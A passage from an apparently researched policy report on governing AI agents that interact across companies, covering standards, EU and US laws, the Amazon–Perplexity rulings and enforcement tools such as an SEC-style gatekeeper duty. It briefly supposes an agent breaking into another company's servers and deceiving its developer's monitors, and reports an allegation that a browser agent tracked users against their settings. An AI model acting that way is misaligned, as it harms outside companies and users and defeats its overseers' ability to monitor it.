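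The Agentic AI Foundation began in December 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed projects to it. Its protocols are in use, so they have more immediate influence than a draft at a formal standards body. But a company can adopt one of them, MCP, without using its optional authorisation rules, and no member has to open its services to other companies' agents.

At the IETF, the OAuth working group has adopted Transaction Tokens, the proposal for carrying a permission along a chain of services. Another group, formed in 2025, is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites with cryptographic signatures. The signatures would help a site distinguish a known agent from an impostor, but the site would still decide whether to admit the agent.

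The ISO/IEC standard closest to isolation is ISO/IEC 27017, which was first published in 2015, before today's agents existed. It advises cloud providers to keep each customer's virtual environment separate from those of other customers. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the bodies that certify compliance. A certificate shows that the broker has a process for identifying and handling AI risks, but not that the broker's model provider separates its caches.

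CEN and CENELEC fell behind schedule with their standards for the AI Act. In October 2025, they adopted emergency measures to finish the main ones by the end of 2026. A finished standard has no special status under the Act until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

### What the laws cover

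The EU AI Act puts its most detailed technical duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to recruit staff or control critical infrastructure. These systems must withstand errors caused by interaction with other systems, resist attempts to manipulate them, and keep logs. Their technical documentation must explain how they interact with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. Suppliers of tools and components, except some open-source suppliers, must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

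These duties bear directly on isolation and interfaces, but they do not prescribe a virtual machine, a separate cache or a message format. Most of the freight example would also fall outside the high-risk category, because booking a truck is not on the list. The warehouse's agent could qualify if it assigned tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour, even though all three agents use the same records.

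The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's amending law had delayed the high-risk duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had given the lack of finished standards as one reason for the delay.

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, protect the models and their infrastructure, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to help show compliance, gives them five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The report goes to the authorities, so it does not replace a notice to the company whose systems an agent has damaged. The Act's rule that people must know when they are dealing with AI protects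 humans, so it does not help the broker's agent either.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. If an agent broke into another company's servers and injured nobody, the developer would often have no duty to report it, unless the agent had also deceived its developer's monitors in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

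Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither state law sets rules for shared caches, access tokens or communication between companies' agents. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits harmful intentional uses.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an even weaker source of technical rules. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might examine how well a signatory isolates its agents, but the commitments contain no standard to audit against, and nobody can enforce them in court.

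The laws focus on powerful models and sensitive uses, so the gap is widest for ordinary operators. The three freight companies, for example, depend mostly on contracts, general data-protection and security law, and the terms of the services they use.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has tried to enforce such terms against an agent that its own customers chose. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can use a shopper's Amazon account to compare products and place orders. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site. Amazon alleged that the assistant did neither and sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

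On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the law by continuing to access Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had collected. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order until it could rule.

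That ruling came on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes it as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. Much depended on how the assistant worked, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out in detail:

1. The shopper asks the assistant to find or buy something.
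2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the shopper's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the shopper's computer carries them out.

Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The court reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who enters a computer system, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so the shopper had accessed Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help. The California claim failed for the same reason, and the court cancelled the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a description of the March order as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, and notes that the appeals court appeared to agree.

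The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the decision covers only the two anti-hacking laws and leaves open claims based on contracts or other civil wrongs. The result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The court was also predicting who would probably win, not giving a final judgment.

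On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

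In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the trial judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge had indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That claim could avoid the problem that defeated Amazon in August, because an employee is a person who can access a computer.

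These rulings concern whether Amazon can use particular laws against Perplexity. They don't require Amazon to serve agents, and the company is still free to try technical barriers. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service.

### Security, competition and users' choice

On security, Amazon argues that a customer's permission does not make an agent safe. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse keeps these details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them, but a website cannot easily check this from outside.

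The customer cannot either. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* describes a lawsuit in which Comet users allege that the browser kept recording the sites they visited after they had switched tracking off. The claim is unproven and concerns the browser's data collection, not its purchases. If it is true, the software did things in those users' name that they had not agreed to.

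Agents also make mistakes that retailers may have to sort out. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* describes a Visa test in which 22 models failed about 43% of shopping tasks. In more than half of those failures, the agent bought something that did not meet the user's requirements. Some payment companies offer protection against such errors, while the electronics chain Best Buy treats an agent's purchase as the customer's own.

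The competition argument is that Amazon has commercial reasons to keep agents out, because it sells advertising on its shopping pages and an agent can ignore advertisements. Amazon and Meta have reportedly discussed letting Muse back in. Jolyen's *Amazon and Meta Reportedly Discuss Muse AI Shopping Integration*, citing Fortune, lists advertising revenue and customer relationships among the unresolved issues. If security were the only concern, proof of identity and safe handling of passwords should be enough to settle the dispute.

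The appeals court gave considerable weight to user choice. It found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, and Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But the court assessed the evidence against one assistant, so its conclusion does not show that every site should admit every agent.

European payments law offers a possible compromise. Banks must let licensed services access a customer's payment account online with the customer's consent, and the services must identify themselves to the bank. The bank can refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to a regulator. This distinguishes security concerns from attempts to block competitors better than leaving the choice entirely to the bank. But the arrangement requires a licensing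 system and a regulator with time to examine refusals, which would be excessive for a small website.

EU competition rules already give users part of such a right. The Digital Markets Act requires designated platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to let users authorise another company to receive their data continuously. An agent could use this provision to obtain a customer's purchase history, but not to place an order.

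For the freight companies, the important question is whether the booking tool's provider competes with its users. If the provider launched its own freight agent, that agent should have to meet the same identity, security and traffic rules as the broker's agent. Otherwise, the provider could give its own agent a commercial advantage and call it a security measure.

### Comparing the means of enforcement

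| Means | Typical speed | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused connection | Milliseconds | Stopping a prohibited request | The agent may use another service |
| Revoked credential | Seconds to minutes | Stopping a compromised agent at several services | Services must check that the credential is still valid |
| Audit | Weeks | Examining controls that outsiders cannot see | It may describe only the period examined |
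| Certification | Months | Helping buyers who cannot run their own tests | Changes to the system can make it out of date |
| Insurance | Before cover starts or renews | Rewarding precautions with lower premiums | Insurers have little loss data for agents |
| Liability | Often years | Paying for harm | The injured party must usually prove who caused it |
| Fine | Months to years | Deterring harm to people with no contract | Small or unlikely fines become a business cost |

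Refusing connections and revoking credentials are the only measures fast enough to stop an agent during an incident, but they don't reverse what it has already done. They act on the agent's immediate access, while the slower measures can change how its operator behaves.

Audits and certificates need to report specific results that another auditor could reproduce, such as "The booking tool refused all 500 test tokens meant for other services." A claim like "The broker uses AI responsibly" is too vague to test. The certificate should name the version tested and expire when the operator replaces the model or changes its permissions. An auditor has a reason to please an operator that chooses and pays it, so the owner of the shared resource could choose the auditor from an approved list instead.

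An insurer could require a working allowlist before covering the broker, or it might exclude AI losses altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Even where cover exists, insurers cannot set premiums that accurately reflect isolation until they have enough claims to compare.

Liability law can protect outsiders who have no contract to rely on, but it has gaps. A new EU product-liability law applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person does not have to prove negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover property used solely for work, so the warehouse could not use it to recover the cost of an idle crew. In many US states, a company also struggles to recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim against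 a party with which it has no contract.

Being based abroad does not always protect a company from a lawsuit. *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a New York judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's case against Oxylabs, an alleged data scraper based in Lithuania. Neither the company's location nor the legitimate uses of its service excused it at that stage. However, Reddit could afford the lawsuit and had identified the company. An outsider attacked by an unidentified agent may not be able to afford a lawsuit or find out whom to sue.

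Fines have to reflect the chance of detection. If a company saves $40,000 by omitting isolation, and regulators catch one violation in 20, a fine must exceed $800,000 to make the omission unprofitable on average ($40,000 ÷ 0.05). California's frontier law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face them. The EU AI Act allows up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the high-risk duties. For smaller businesses, the limit is the lower amount.

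### A gatekeeper's duty from the stock market

A regulator can also require the company that provides access to carry out the checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Some brokers had let customers send orders to exchanges under the brokers' names without passing through the brokers' controls. The rule ended that practice by requiring brokers to check orders before they reached the market.

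Here, "broker" means a stockbroker. The closest equivalent in the freight example is the provider of the booking tool, through which the three companies reach carriers.

| Stockbroker's control | Equivalent for the booking tool |
|---|---|
| Block orders above a preset credit or capital limit | Cap each company's bookings at $50,000 a day |
| Reject orders with an abnormal price or size | Refuse any truck above $5,000 |
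| Reject apparent duplicates | Refuse a second truck for the same container |
| Admit only approved people and accounts | Require a valid token from a known company |
| Send trading reports to supervisory staff immediately | Alert the provider's staff to unusual bookings |

The dispatcher set a price limit of $20,000 when she meant $2,000. These controls would catch that mistake if the agent tried to book a truck for more than $5,000. They would also stop repeated bookings after a lost reply.

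The rule makes the stockbroker clearly responsible for its controls. The broker can buy them from another company but must generally keep them under its direct and exclusive control. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. A similar duty would have helped Anthropic and Irregular, because one named company would have had to confirm that the internet connection was closed.

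A rule that requires controls does not guarantee that they will work. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. The SEC found that its controls were inadequate and that staff had not acted on 97 emails an internal system sent them about an error before trading opened. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, in the first case under the SEC's market access rule. The trading loss was nearly 40 times larger, so the firm already had a strong financial reason to install better controls but had not done so.

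The model works poorly for harms that can't be priced or measured. A false arrival date would pass every check in the table, and so would each part of the smuggler's job. If the provider had to judge the purpose of every booking, it would either monitor intrusively or refuse many bookings by mistake.

Stock exchanges also control access, because only approved members can trade on them directly. But a freight agent can use a competing booking tool, send an email or fill in a form on a carrier's website. If only one tool had to make these checks, careless operators could move to the others. A rule would therefore have to cover all services above a certain size or all those that can commit a company to a payment.

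A trader rejected by one stockbroker can apply to another, but a freight company may find that only one tool serves its port. If the law requires that tool's provider to control access, the provider could use this duty as an excuse to exclude a rival. To prevent this, a regulator could require the provider to publish its limits, apply them to its own agents, explain each lasting refusal, and allow appeals to someone outside the company. In an emergency, the provider could impose a temporary block immediately but would have to explain it the next day.
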